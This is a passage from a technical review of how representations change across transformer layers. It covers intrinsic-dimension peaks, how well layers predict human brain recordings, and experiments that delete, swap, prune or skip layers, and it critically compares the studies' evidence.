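For proteins, the label was the superfamily, a group with a common ancestor and a similar structure. Neighbours from the same family were excluded, so that only distant relatives counted. The share of neighbours from the same superfamily was practically zero at the input, grew smoothly during the ID peak, reached about 0.8 on the low-dimensional plateau, and fell to 0.4 by the last layer. In image GPT, the share of neighbours from the same image class was highest at about 40% of the depth, where the two larger models have their ID minimum. This maximum was 0.15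 in the smallest model and 0.35 in the largest.

The two groups agree more than their conclusions suggest. Cheng and colleagues asked where information first becomes readable and found that it mostly stays readable afterwards, so it is also readable at the ID minimum that follows. It is unclear why the nearest-neighbour measure improves as the dimension falls, when probe accuracy hardly changes.

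The type of classifier alone could explain this. In a made-up set of 10,000 reviews, one coordinate is 0.5 for positive reviews and −0.5 for negative ones. Forty other coordinates vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. A linear classifier can separate the two groups perfectly using only the first coordinate. A review's nearest neighbours depend on all 41 coordinates, and only about 60% of them share its label, compared with 50% by chance.

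Suppose the later layers shrink 35 of the other coordinates almost to zero. The dimension falls, and nearly every nearest neighbour has the right label, but the linear classifier is no more accurate than before. A researcher using a linear probe would find the sentiment in the high-dimensional layers, while one using nearest neighbours would find it in the low-dimensional ones. The same reasoning could explain the drop at the end of the protein models. If the last layers add large differences related to individual amino acids, a protein's neighbours change even if its superfamily can still be decoded.

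Cheng and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come from this difference in classifiers and from a difference in pooling. They used the last token, whereas Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all tokens. Acevedo and colleagues compared the two pooling methods on their translations. Averaging over more tokens made the representations of a sentence and its translation predict each other much better, but the best layers were central with either method. At least in DeepSeek-V3, pooling therefore seems to affect how clearly the representations reflect meaning more than which layers reflect it best.

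The subject matter also differs, since neither the protein models nor image GPT has to produce anything like a next word. The studies can be compared most directly on sentiment, which both groups studied in language models. In Llama 2 70B, Valeriani and colleagues found the best match between neighbours and sentiment at 30% of the depth, in the first dip after the first ID peak, though they call this analysis preliminary. The two studies used different model sizes, texts, pooling and classifiers. The simplest way to settle the matter would be to apply both kinds of classifier to the same language-model representations, which neither study did.

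Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, found a third pattern, in which one kind of meaning is clearest before the peak. They studied the representations of the last token of each prompt, using 9,181 multiple-choice MMLU questions on 57 academic subjects. In Llama-3-8B, the intrinsic dimension rose from 2.5 after the first attention block to 14 near layer 16, then fell sharply over the next three layers. They grouped the representations into clusters and scored how well the clusters matched the subjects, from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match).

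When each prompt included five solved examples, the score reached 0.82 at around layer 3 or 4, long before the ID peak. Without examples, it stayed below 0.27 and was roughly level until layer 13. The dataset supplies only five example questions per subject, so prompts on the same subject would contain the same five examples. Some prompts may therefore be neighbours because most of their text is identical, which would account for part of the high score.

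After layer 16, the number of clusters in the five-example condition dropped from 60–70 to 10–20, and clusters in the later layers corresponded more to the letter of the answer than to the subject. This change can be located more precisely than the plateaus in the probing experiments. However, the method uses the estimated ID to compute the density of points, so the clusters are not fully independent evidence.

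Llama-2-7B had no ID peak on these questions, but its clusters still changed in the same two steps, so the switch from subjects to answers can happen without a peak.

### Which sentence structures change the dimension

The studies above compare layers on one body of text. Baroni and colleagues instead compared pairs of English sentence types, where linguists consider one type in each pair more complex. If a difference in structure changes the ID only from a certain layer onward, the model may begin to treat the two structures differently at that layer. They used the ID peak of each of their six models on ordinary text as a reference.

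| Simpler sentences | More complex sentences | Layers where the complex ones have higher ID |
|---|---|---|
| four clauses joined by "and" | the same clauses joined by "that", each nested in the one before | from the peak, or just before it, onward |
| "Bill excluded the driver that was escaping" | "The driver that Bill excluded was escaping" | mostly before the peak |
| "The boy of the mother who gave birth got cold" | "The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold" | most layers, by a small margin |

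In the last pair, only the mother can have given birth in the first sentence, while in the second it might be the friend.

The nesting contrast best fits the idea of a change at the peak. The two curves overlap in nearly all layers before the peak, and from then on the nested sentences have clearly higher ID. Qwen is the only model in which the curves separate much earlier. The gap is weaker with three clauses and absent or very small with two. Vocabulary differences cannot explain the gap, because the sentences in each pair contain the same words apart from the conjunction.

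Baroni and colleagues also computed the information imbalance between matched sentences. It was generally below 0.1, as expected for sentences that share almost all their words. But in five of the six models it became asymmetric at the ID peak, with the nested sentences predicting the neighbours of the flat ones better than the reverse. The researchers point out that "The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting" contains all the information in the version with "and", and also specifies what the blacksmith is babbling.

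These differences may depend more on what information reaches the last token than on how complex the sentence is. In a nested sentence, the last clause depends on all the clauses before it, so its final token is more likely to carry information from them. When clauses are joined with "and", the last one doesn't depend on the earlier ones. The second contrast supports this explanation, because the supposedly simpler sentences, whose last word lies inside a nested clause, had *higher* ID after the peak in four of the six models. The researchers suggest the same connection.

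The complex sentences were also slightly harder for every model to predict. That difficulty alone should not raise the ID, because randomly shuffled text is far harder to predict and has a lower ID.

Of the three contrasts, only nesting consistently appears at the ID peak. The second contrast appears earlier, and Baroni and colleagues suggest that it reflects a lower-level process of matching a verb to a distant subject. Ambiguity has no clear relation to the peak. The peak therefore may not mark the point where models begin all their deeper analysis of a sentence. Different aspects of a sentence seem to affect the representations at different depths, even within the same model.

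### When the answer to a question becomes readable

Joshi and colleagues looked for the layer at which a model's answer to a multiple-choice question becomes fixed. They used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to a layer's vector, to check after each layer whether the correct letter scored highest.

On COPA, the test of causal reasoning, accuracy rose decisively while the ID of the MLP outputs was falling from its peak. The paper reports that the sharpest rise in accuracy on MMLU always came after the ID peak, but it also describes the ID curve for MMLU's science questions as fairly flat, with accuracy rising steadily and no marked compression. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, so COPA is the clearer example.

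On arithmetic, by contrast, answers in the larger Pythia models became readable just after the ID of the residual stream reached a low. A peak in dimension is therefore not a general sign that an answer is about to appear. The peaks were in the MLP outputs, so the two results also come from different parts of the network. Joshi and colleagues describe the link between dimension and decisions as correlational.

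Their results are still broadly consistent with those of Doimo and colleagues, who used a method that does not involve the unembedding and found clusters of answers in the second half of the network. Fine-tuning on such questions made the clusters more distinct and raised the maximum ID in Llama-3-8B from 14 to 21, at the same layer.

Both methods test for the letter of the answer, so they may not show when the model identifies the correct option. The model could do this in earlier layers and convert the option to a letter only in later ones. A sudden rise in accuracy could then mark only the conversion.

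## Which layers best predict human brain recordings

The tests described so far evaluate layers using tasks and labels that researchers chose. Brain recordings are independent of the model's training task. If the layers around the ID peak also best predict how people's brains respond to language, the peak may reflect something about language itself, not only how transformers are built.

### How an encoding model works

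In a typical experiment, a volunteer listens to a story in a scanner. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a signal related to blood oxygen about every two seconds, in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers run the same story through a language model and keep the vectors from one layer. An *encoding model* is a linear map from those vectors to the recorded signal. Because blood flow lags behind brain activity, the map for voxel $v$ uses the vectors from the four preceding scans:

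$$\hat y_v(t)=\sum_{\tau=1}^{4} w_{v,\tau}\cdot x_\ell(t-\tau)$$

Here $x_\ell(t)$ is layer $\ell$'s representation of the words heard around scan $t$, and $w_{v,\tau}$ contains the weights to fit. With 4,096 numbers per vector and four delays, each voxel has 16,384 weights, so researchers fit them by ridge regression, which penalises large weights to limit overfitting.

They then predict the signal for stories not used in the fitting and correlate the prediction with the recording. The average correlation over voxels is the layer's *brain score*. Like a probe, an encoding model shows what information a linear map can extract from a layer. A high score does not show that the brain and the model compute that information in the same way.

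### The two-phase claim

*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) compared brain scores with ID profiles. Emily Cheng also led the study of five language models described earlier, so the two studies are not fully independent. The recordings came from three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. The models were OPT 125M, OPT 1.3B, OPT 13B and Pythia 6.9B. The researchers used GRIDE to estimate ID on 10,000 extracts from the Pile instead of on the stories, so that the estimates would reflect how each layer handles text in general.

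Across layers, the correlation between intrinsic dimension (ID) and brain score, averaged over voxels, was between 0.85 and 0.96 in the four models. The number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance gave similar results. The participation ratio also correlated with brain score in OPT, but in Pythia the correlation was −0.05.

The researchers also measured nine Pythia checkpoints, from training step 1,000 to step 143,000. ID and brain score grew at similar rates, with a correlation of 0.94 across all layers and checkpoints. Any two quantities that grow during training will correlate, so the location of the ID peak is more informative. It moved during training and settled at layer 13, where the brain score also peaked, so the peak does not simply follow from a layer's position in the architecture.

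Cheng and Antonello infer that models process text in two phases, first composing abstract features and then predicting the next token. All layers have the same architecture, training data and loss, so they reason that layers can differ only because later ones build on earlier ones or because the last ones are under pressure to produce a prediction. In their account, building up a representation of the text raises both ID and brain score, while preparing the prediction lowers both. As models grew larger and trained for longer, the best layer for predicting the brain moved earlier, which they take as a sign that the first phase takes up fewer layers.

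Two further observations support a change near the peak. In OPT-1.3B, the brain score is highest at layer 17 of 24. The next-token loss, measured at each layer through a separately trained linear map, starts to fall sharply at the same layer. A chart of similarity between all pairs of layers shows at least two blocks of similar layers that meet roughly at the ID peak. The shared-work claim predicts such blocks, but the chart compares the layers' representations, not what each layer contributes.

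The turn in the loss is more gradual in Pythia than in OPT. OPT also has the late, narrow ID peak, so the best evidence for a sharp boundary again comes from OPT. The researchers say two families are too few for a general conclusion.

Their argument also works without phases, because both pressures could act at every layer while the balance between them shifts slowly, as in the made-up curve for embedding quality.

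### Nine language and speech models

*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, by the same two researchers and Aditya Vaidya, extended the comparison to six language models and three speech models. It also added electrocorticography (ECoG) recordings, made with electrodes placed directly on the brain, from nine people listening to a 30-minute podcast.

| Model | Layers | ID peak | Best layer, fMRI | Best layer, ECoG | Correlation of ID with fMRI score |
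|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 12 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0.90 |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 15 | 17 | 15 | 0.82 |
| OPT-13B | 40 | 25 | 29 | 24 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.33 (not significant) |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 11 | 0.94 |
| WavLM-base-plus | 12 | 9 | 10 | 7 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| WavLM-large | 24 | 20 | 19 | 22 | 0.90 |
| Whisper-large, encoder only | 32 | 30 | 32 | 31 | 0.97 |

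The high correlations within single models are easy to obtain, because two curves that rise and then fall can correlate strongly even if nothing else connects them. For example, two parabolas over 32 layers that peak at layers 13 and 16 have a correlation of 0.83. Neighbouring layers also have similar values, so 32 layers provide far fewer than 32 independent observations. A significance test that shuffled the layers freely would ignore this dependence and underestimate the probability of chance agreement.

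The positions of the peaks are better evidence, because models with a deeper ID peak also tend to have a deeper best layer. In OPT, the ID peak lies at 63% to 75% of the depth and the best fMRI layer at 67% to 73%. In Pythia, both lie between 33% and 50%. Across the nine models, the two relative depths in the table have a correlation of about 0.95. The models come from only four families, but a general tendency for measures to peak near the middle would not produce this pattern.

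The Whisper result also fits the two-phase account. The encoder's intrinsic dimension and brain scores both peak at or near its last layer. Whisper has a separate decoder that writes the transcript, so the encoder does not have to prepare a prediction in its last layers.

The evidence counts against the main rival explanation considered, that models resemble the brain primarily because both predict upcoming words. Next-token prediction improved all the way to the last layer, while brain scores peaked at 40% to 70% of the depth. When a regression included both ID and surprisal, ID accounted for the fMRI scores and surprisal added nothing. With ECoG, both mattered, but ID had about four times the effect. Outperforming surprisal is not a demanding test of ID, however. Surprisal falls steadily across the layers, so it cannot match scores that rise and then fall, and many other quantities that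 peak in the middle layers could match them too.

The relation is strongest in the frontal and temporal regions that process language, but it fails near the primary auditory cortex, which handles basic properties of sound. Similarity to that region also drove the brain scores of WavLM-base-plus, the clearest exception among the models.

### What happens to ID when a model learns from brain data

To go beyond correlations, the researchers fine-tuned WavLM-base-plus to predict fMRI responses from its ninth layer, with a separate model for each of the three listeners. For every listener, fine-tuning raised brain scores, as intended. It also raised ID and let a linear map recover more about the meaning of the word being spoken.

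In this experiment, the researchers changed how well a layer predicts the brain and measured the effect on ID. To test whether raising ID improves brain prediction, they built random features with increasing ID and no learned knowledge of language. These features predicted fMRI slightly better as their ID grew, but the correlation levelled off at about 0.04, even with an ID above 150. The best layers of the trained models exceeded 0.1 with a lower ID. The researchers conclude that high ID is a by-product of learning rich features of language and does not itself make a layer predict the brain well.

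A comparison in the paper's appendix weakens the link further. The researchers fine-tuned the same layer of WavLM-base-plus to match Llama-3-8B's representations of the same input. Brain scores and semantic content again rose in the middle layers, but ID did not. This conflicts with the paper's conclusion that the three properties "mirror each other". Training on brain data may raise ID for a reason specific to those data.

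Two details of the method also call for caution:

- **Neighbourhood size.** In the later layers of WavLM-base-plus, including the ninth, the estimate used only the first and second neighbours, where noise has the most influence. Doubling the neighbourhood size moved the original model's ID peak from layer 9 to layer 6.
- **Choice of voxels.** The fine-tuning procedure comes from *BrainWavLM* (2025), which found that training on the whole cortex made the model's final layers more semantic and less acoustic. Training on auditory cortex alone instead produced better models of low-level sound processing. Semantic voxels outnumber auditory ones, so the gain in semantic content depends partly on which voxels the model learns to predict.

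The researchers acknowledge that ID measures how many ways representations vary but does not identify the features behind that variation, and that only the probing results give some indication of what those features are. They also write that they "do not purport to present the full causal story". Fine-tuning one layer also cannot show where a phase begins or ends.

### Predicting visual cortex from captions

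Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, used brain scans of eight people who had viewed the same 906 photographs without descriptions. The researchers collected captions of the photographs written by people and by five vision-language models, passed them through text-only language models, and used each layer's vectors to predict activity in visual areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies or places.

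The researchers examined ID most closely in the two models that best predicted brain recordings, Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding. Brain scores peaked at layers 26 to 29 in Qwen3 and 31 to 35 in KaLM, immediately after each model's last stretch of high-ID layers. The researchers suggest that abstract linguistic information emerges in that stretch and then helps predict activity in visual cortex.

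The result extends the pattern to a different kind of stimulus, but here the best layers come after the peak, not at or close to it as in the studies of speech and stories. The profiles also have more than one stretch of high ID. Bavaresco and colleagues compare the brain scores with the last stretch, whereas the original claim about language models concerned the first peak. With several stretches, a brain-score peak is more likely to fall near one of them by chance.

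The two-phase account also needs a different explanation for why the later layers do worse in these models. Their developers had fine-tuned them to produce useful embeddings, so preparing to predict the next token is a less obvious cause.

The best layer also depended on the brain region and the method of comparison. Besides encoding models, Bavaresco and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, which tests whether pictures with similar brain responses also have captions with similar vectors. For face and body areas, the match was closest at layer 24 in Qwen3 and at layers 24 to 34 in KaLM. For place areas, it was closest at layers 31 and 46, well after the high-ID stretch.

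### Results that place the best layer elsewhere

In most studies, intermediate layers predict brain recordings best. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies and found this general trend, but with wide variation. LLaMA models peaked relatively early, OPT peaked about three-quarters of the way through, and some video models got worse with depth from the early layers onward. Because the studies differ in data and methods, they treat effects of depth as qualitative patterns only.

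*Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) found that intermediate layers predicted brain recordings better than the last layer in a study of 14 open models. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) found that middle layers were typically best for brain regions that respond to a concept in sentences, word clouds or pictures. In *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026), Llama-3.1's scores peaked at intermediate layers both when people spoke and when they listened. During listening, however, scores in primary auditory cortex tended to rise again in the last tenth of the network.

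*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) reports a different pattern, using 19 models and recordings from six people reading 243 separate sentences. Brain scores rose steadily with depth in causal models, and they peaked in the final layers of most causal models and all bidirectional ones. The sentences averaged 13 words, while the podcast studies gave the models at least 256 tokens of context. Parra also averaged the token vectors in causal models instead of using the last one. Either difference could change which layer scores best, but no one has tested whether they explain the disagreement.

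*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) replaced the layers' vectors with measures of how much each preceding word contributed to the next-word prediction. With these features, early or late layers predicted voxel activity better than middle ones. Middle layers therefore need not predict brain recordings best when researchers measure how the model uses its input, even if they do when researchers use the layers' vectors.

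*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct challenge. Yang and colleagues tested mainly versions of BERT on brain recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. Neither ID nor surprisal reproduced the pattern of brain scores across layers. The well-predicted brain regions were also much the same at every depth. Yang and colleagues suggest that brain scores mostly reflect information about word meanings that persists through the network. Their focus on BERT may explain part of the difference from the OPT and Pythia results, since BERT-like encoders also differ from causal models in the geometry of their middle layers.

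Dimension is also an unreliable predictor of brain scores across different models. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) found that the participation ratio, a measure of dimension, did not correlate well with how accurately models predicted neural responses. Accuracy depends on which directions carry the variation as well as how many there are, so two layers with the same dimension can have very different brain scores.

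A high score may also have little to do with advanced language processing. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) found that when researchers assign individual data points to training and test sets at random, a trivial feature can outperform language models by exploiting the similarity of recordings made close together in time. When the test sets were contiguous instead, sentence length, sentence position and fixed word vectors explained most of the trained models' scores on the dataset examined. Simple features like these could raise the scores of many layers at once. The fMRI scores in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* avoid the random-split problem because the researchers tested on three separate stories, but its ECoG scores come from a single podcast, which leaves no separate story to test on.

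The advantage of middle layers can also be small. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, tested 36 transformers with 4 to 12 layers and found that correlation with brain recordings followed an inverted U across the layers of every one. The fMRI correlation for layers between half and three-quarters of the depth was 0.031 higher than for the input layer, but only 0.011 higher than for the output layer. The difference from the output layer was statistically clear, but such a small decline is not evidence that the later layers switch to a different kind of processing.

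## What happens when layers are removed, swapped or skipped

Most of the evidence so far comes from observing a network without changing it. Researchers can also delete, swap or repeat layers and measure how much worse the output gets. If neighbouring layers make small corrections of the same kind, deleting one or swapping two should do little harm. The harm should be much greater where the kind of work changes, because later layers would receive input they cannot use.

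### What tolerance of deletion can show

Jastrzębski and colleagues gave refinement a form that does not depend on deleting anything. If a layer adds a small update $u_\ell$ to the vector $h_{\ell-1}$, the loss changes to

$$\mathcal{L}(h_{\ell-1}+u_\ell)\approx\mathcal{L}(h_{\ell-1})+u_\ell\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{\ell-1}}$$

A layer refines, in this sense, if the last term is negative on average, meaning that its update moves the vector in a direction that lowers the loss. The approximation holds only for small updates. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that the later layers of their image networks mainly refine, while the earlier ones mainly learn new features.

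*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* recounts that residual image networks tolerate layer deletion, but convolutional networks without residual connections do not. The paper repeats the experiment on transformers and finds that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer raised perplexity by a barely perceptible amount.

The failure of networks without residual connections suggests that much of this tolerance comes from the additive design. To see why, suppose two adjacent layers add linear updates, $Ah$ and $Bh$, to an input $h$, and each update is at most 5% as long as the input. In the normal order, the layers turn $h$ into $h+Ah+Bh+BAh$. Reversing them changes only the last term, from $BAh$ to $ABh$, so the result moves by at most 0.5% of the length of $h$. Deleting the first layer removes $Ah+BAh$, which can be about 5% of that length.

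The calculation doesn't depend on what $A$ and $B$ do, so it holds even if the two layers do unrelated work. Small updates are enough to make a network robust to deletions, and even more robust to swaps. A jump in damage could also reflect a change in the size of the updates rather than their purpose. Deletion experiments therefore need to be combined with evidence about what each layer contributes.

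### Deleting and swapping single layers

Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They compared each changed model's predictions with the original's on a million tokens from the Pile. The changed models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the most likely next token. That range can't include the first layer, because deleting it or swapping it with the second was catastrophic in every model. The last layers were also sensitive, although GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions when the last two layers were swapped.

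Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some operations can run in either order, and they call for further experiments. The calculation above gives a simpler reason to expect this result.

The clearest jumps in damage are therefore at the two ends of the network. Lad and colleagues explain the jump at the start by treating layer 1 as an extension of the token embedding, so that deleting it gives the later layers a kind of input they never received in training. In some models, deleting layer 1 has a further effect because that layer also creates the first token's very long vector.

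Their paper also reports block-like structure in a chart of CKA similarity between all pairs of layers in models including GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B. The chart is only weak evidence for the shared-work claim because it compares the layers' representations rather than what each layer contributes.

### The evidence for four stages

The four-stage proposal rests more on what the layers contribute than on the effects of deleting them. Lad and colleagues looked for signs of the four stages in 16 models from five families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

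| Stage | Evidence from inside the layers | How the evidence changes with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and some heads join the parts of a word | attention becomes gradually less local |
| Feature engineering | probes can tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | accuracy rises, peaks in the middle and declines |
| Prediction ensembling | "prediction neurons" appear | they begin near the middle and are most common at about 85% of the depth |
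| Residual sharpening | "suppression neurons" become common and MLP updates grow | they increase sharply in the last few layers |

Each neuron in the last two rows is a single unit of an MLP block that adds a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Multiplying $w$ by the unembedding gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens and have little effect on the rest, while suppression neurons strongly lower the scores of a few.

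This is good evidence for the shared-work claim because it comes from the model's weights and concerns what a layer adds, not what has accumulated in the residual stream. It also separates the first half of a network, where prediction neurons are rare, from the second. However, the boundary is gradual because these neurons become more common over many layers. Lad and colleagues add that individual tokens may follow different paths.

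They also tested the last stage by taking blocks of five layers and running each layer in the block twice. Repeating layers from the second half made the model's final predictions more confident, and repeating those at 80% to 90% of the depth improved benchmark scores. Running a layer twice should help if it makes a correction that the network has not yet completed, so these late layers fit the description of refinement well.

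The first two stages have weaker support. As with embedding quality, a steady build-up followed by a steady loss could produce the mid-depth peak in probe accuracy. The evidence for detokenization includes attention heads such as one in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, which carries information from the earlier parts of a word to its last token. Such heads show that detokenization happens in early layers, but not that most other processing starts only after it finishes.

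### Skipping, shuffling and repeating the middle layers

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) changed many layers at once, mainly in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large. Each experiment left equal numbers of layers untouched at the start and end of the model and altered every layer in between. They tested the altered Llama, without retraining it, on science questions, common sense, pronoun resolution, word prediction and mathematical word problems.

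| Change to the middle layers of Llama 2 7B | Average damage |
|---|---|
| All layers receive the same input, their outputs are averaged, and the step runs three times | least |
| The layers run in random order | |
| The layers run in reverse order | |
| All layers receive the same input and their outputs are averaged once | |
| The network skips the layers | |
| Copies of the centre layer replace all the others | most |

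Running the layers in the wrong order did less damage than removing them. A middle layer can therefore still be useful when its input comes from the wrong layer, as one would expect if the layers used a common representation and did not depend heavily on one another.

The last row shows that performance quickly fell to the level of guessing when copies of one middle layer replaced others. This is evidence against the simplest form of refinement, in which the middle layers all apply nearly the same correction. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation but perform different functions. They also found that the repeated layer pushed the vectors away from the region that later layers were trained on, which helps explain why the copies did more harm than skipping layers. The results are still consistent with a looser form of refinement, in which each layer makes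 its own small correction toward the same output.

The success of the looped version is less informative than it looks. Each layer's output is its input plus an update, so averaging the outputs of $M$ layers gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(h+u_i)=h+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}u_i$$

With ten layers, a single pass therefore adds only a tenth of their combined update. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of loops grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers run in parallel. They introduced loops to test whether some layers contribute only after others have prepared the input. But the same proportional pattern would appear if loops helped only by restoring the update to its normal size.

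These experiments distinguish the two ends of the network from a large middle section. In Llama 2 13B, the similarity between layers suggested separate groups for the first layer, the next three, the middle, and the last one or two. Mistral 7B responded to the changes much as Llama 2 7B did, while Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order. But each altered range was centred on the middle of the network, so the design is poorly suited to finding a boundary inside that range, such as one at layer 7 or 20.

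### Pruning the late layers

Pruning permanently removes layers to make a model smaller and faster. Csordás and colleagues report that Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), removed half of a network's layers with no significant effect on the multiple-choice test MMLU, though performance on mathematics fell. Cheng and colleagues cite that paper and ShortGPT, a 2024 pruning study by Xin Men and colleagues, as evidence that late layers resemble one another more than early ones do, and that removing late layers other than the last does less damage than removing earlier ones.

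Cheng and colleagues say that this fully agrees with their account of analysis followed by refinement. It does agree, but it also fits another explanation. If late updates are small relative to the residual stream, late layers would be both similar and easy to remove, whether or not an earlier phase had ended.

The measured effect of removing layers also depends on the test. An MMLU answer is one of four letters, so a model can still choose correctly when its probabilities have become much less precise. A mathematical solution may be 100 tokens long, and one wrong digit can spoil it. If pruning lowered the chance of getting each token right from 99.9% to 99%, the chance of getting all 100 right would fall from about 90% to 37%.

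Sun and colleagues instead suggest that mathematics is sensitive because step-by-step reasoning depends more on the order of the layers. In one of their examples, a model with its middle layers running in parallel set up the right calculation for the price of some clothes but gave 16.50 × 3 as 50.50. That error fits either explanation. A test with one-token arithmetic answers would help distinguish them.

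Pruning results are also weak evidence for where a phase begins and ends, because different choices of layers to remove can work about equally well. *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (2024) selects layers to prune by measuring how small-scale features in the shape of the point cloud persist from layer to layer. This method often removed different layers than two similarity-based methods did, yet the pruned models performed comparably.

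### Which later computations depend on a layer

Csordás and colleagues used skipping to ask a more precise question: when a layer is missing, which later layers change what they do? Let $u_\ell$ be layer $\ell$'s normal update and $\bar u_\ell$ its update when the model skips an earlier layer. The effect of the skip on layer $\ell$ is

$$\frac{\|u_\ell-\bar u_\ell\|}{\|u_\ell\|}$$

The measurements use the largest value over all tokens and examples, so that even a rare dependence would show up. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed the updates of later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the model's current prediction about as much. The late layers therefore matter for the prediction but mostly do not build on one another.

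In a second version, the researchers skipped the layer only for tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on them, except for a few layers at the very top. Skipping one in the first half did affect them, so the first half is where the model prepares information that it will use again.

The architecture alone would produce part of this pattern. A token's vector can influence later tokens only through attention in the layers above, and a late layer has few layers above it. Relative update size should also shrink with depth. If all updates were perpendicular and equally long, an update's length relative to the residual stream would be about $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, or 0.16 at layer 40 and 0.11 at layer 80. Both effects are gradual, but the measured drop near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B is steep, so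 the drop is better evidence for a boundary between phases than the general tolerance of layer deletion is.

The transition did not appear to move when problems became harder. Csordás and colleagues computed a "depth score", the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. The score stayed about the same across difficulty levels in a set of mathematics problems and across questions that needed different numbers of reasoning steps. They used only 20 examples for each level, but the result suggests that the transition's position depends more on the network than on the text.

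Another experiment supports gradual change. The researchers trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. Each layer of the small model best matched the layer at the same relative depth in the large one, forming a diagonal. They infer that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more and smaller steps. If phases were strongly separated, each layer should have matched every layer in the corresponding phase, producing blocks. Some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others, but the diagonal was the main pattern. The experiment covered only one pair of models and again compared accumulated representations.

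Newer models do not all divide at the middle. In Qwen 3 14B, the late layers' relative updates shrank less than in Llama. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to work independently and store information, which the model began to combine across tokens only around layer 40 of 64. Its late layers still had little effect on later tokens. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extended this work to Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to follow instructions and to reason at length. It reports that models underuse their depth across sizes, kinds of training and tasks, but says that the field needs better-validated measures of effective depth.

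### Reading predictions from the middle layers

If late layers refine a prediction, researchers should be able to read an earlier version of it from middle layers. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer's vector, which assumes that the layer stores predictions in the same form as the last one. The tuned lens avoids this assumption by training a map $A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell$ for each layer, so that applying the unembedding to the result gives probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The map corrects for predictions stored in a rotated or shifted form, but it may also find a prediction in information the model has not yet used.

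Csordás and colleagues used the logit lens to compare Llama 3.1 70B's intermediate predictions with its final ones. The overlap between the five most likely tokens at a layer and at the output began to rise sharply near the middle of the network, at about the depth where the layers' updates shrink and stop affecting later tokens. Lad and colleagues describe a steadier change in their smaller models, where predictions stay uncertain until about the middle and then become more confident layer by layer.

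Predictions thus converge gradually over the second half of the network. The convergence has a fairly clear start, but the logit lens is least reliable there. If the model changed how it encodes predictions at mid-depth, the lens would miss any improvement before that point. Lad and colleagues' prediction neurons do not provide fully independent support, because they identified them with the same unembedding that the lens uses. Cheng and Antonello's trained linear maps, which avoid some of this bias, showed a sharp turn in OPT-1.3B but a more gradual one in Pythia.

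Probabilities can also make a steady change look sudden. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and each of 32 layers adds 0.5 to the correct token's score relative to the other's, raising the difference from −8 to +8. The probability of the correct token is 12% after layer 12 and 88% after layer 20, so about three-quarters of the change in probability happens in a quarter of the layers.

### The boundaries compared with the ID peak

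Several of these models, or close relatives, also have a measured ID profile. The studies give most boundaries as fractions of depth, so the layer numbers below are approximate conversions.

| Model | ID peak on ordinary text | Boundaries from interventions and layer contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B (32 layers) | about layers 6 or 7 to 20, highest at 13 | first layer; prediction neurons from about layer 16 and most common near 27 |
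| Llama 3 8B and 3.1 8B (32 layers) | about layers 6 or 7 to 20 in Llama 3 | updates shrink near layer 16 in Llama 3.1 |
| Mistral 7B (32 layers) | about layers 6 or 7 to 20 | the first few and last few layers |
| GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | highest at layer 20 | first layer; prediction neurons from about layer 24 |

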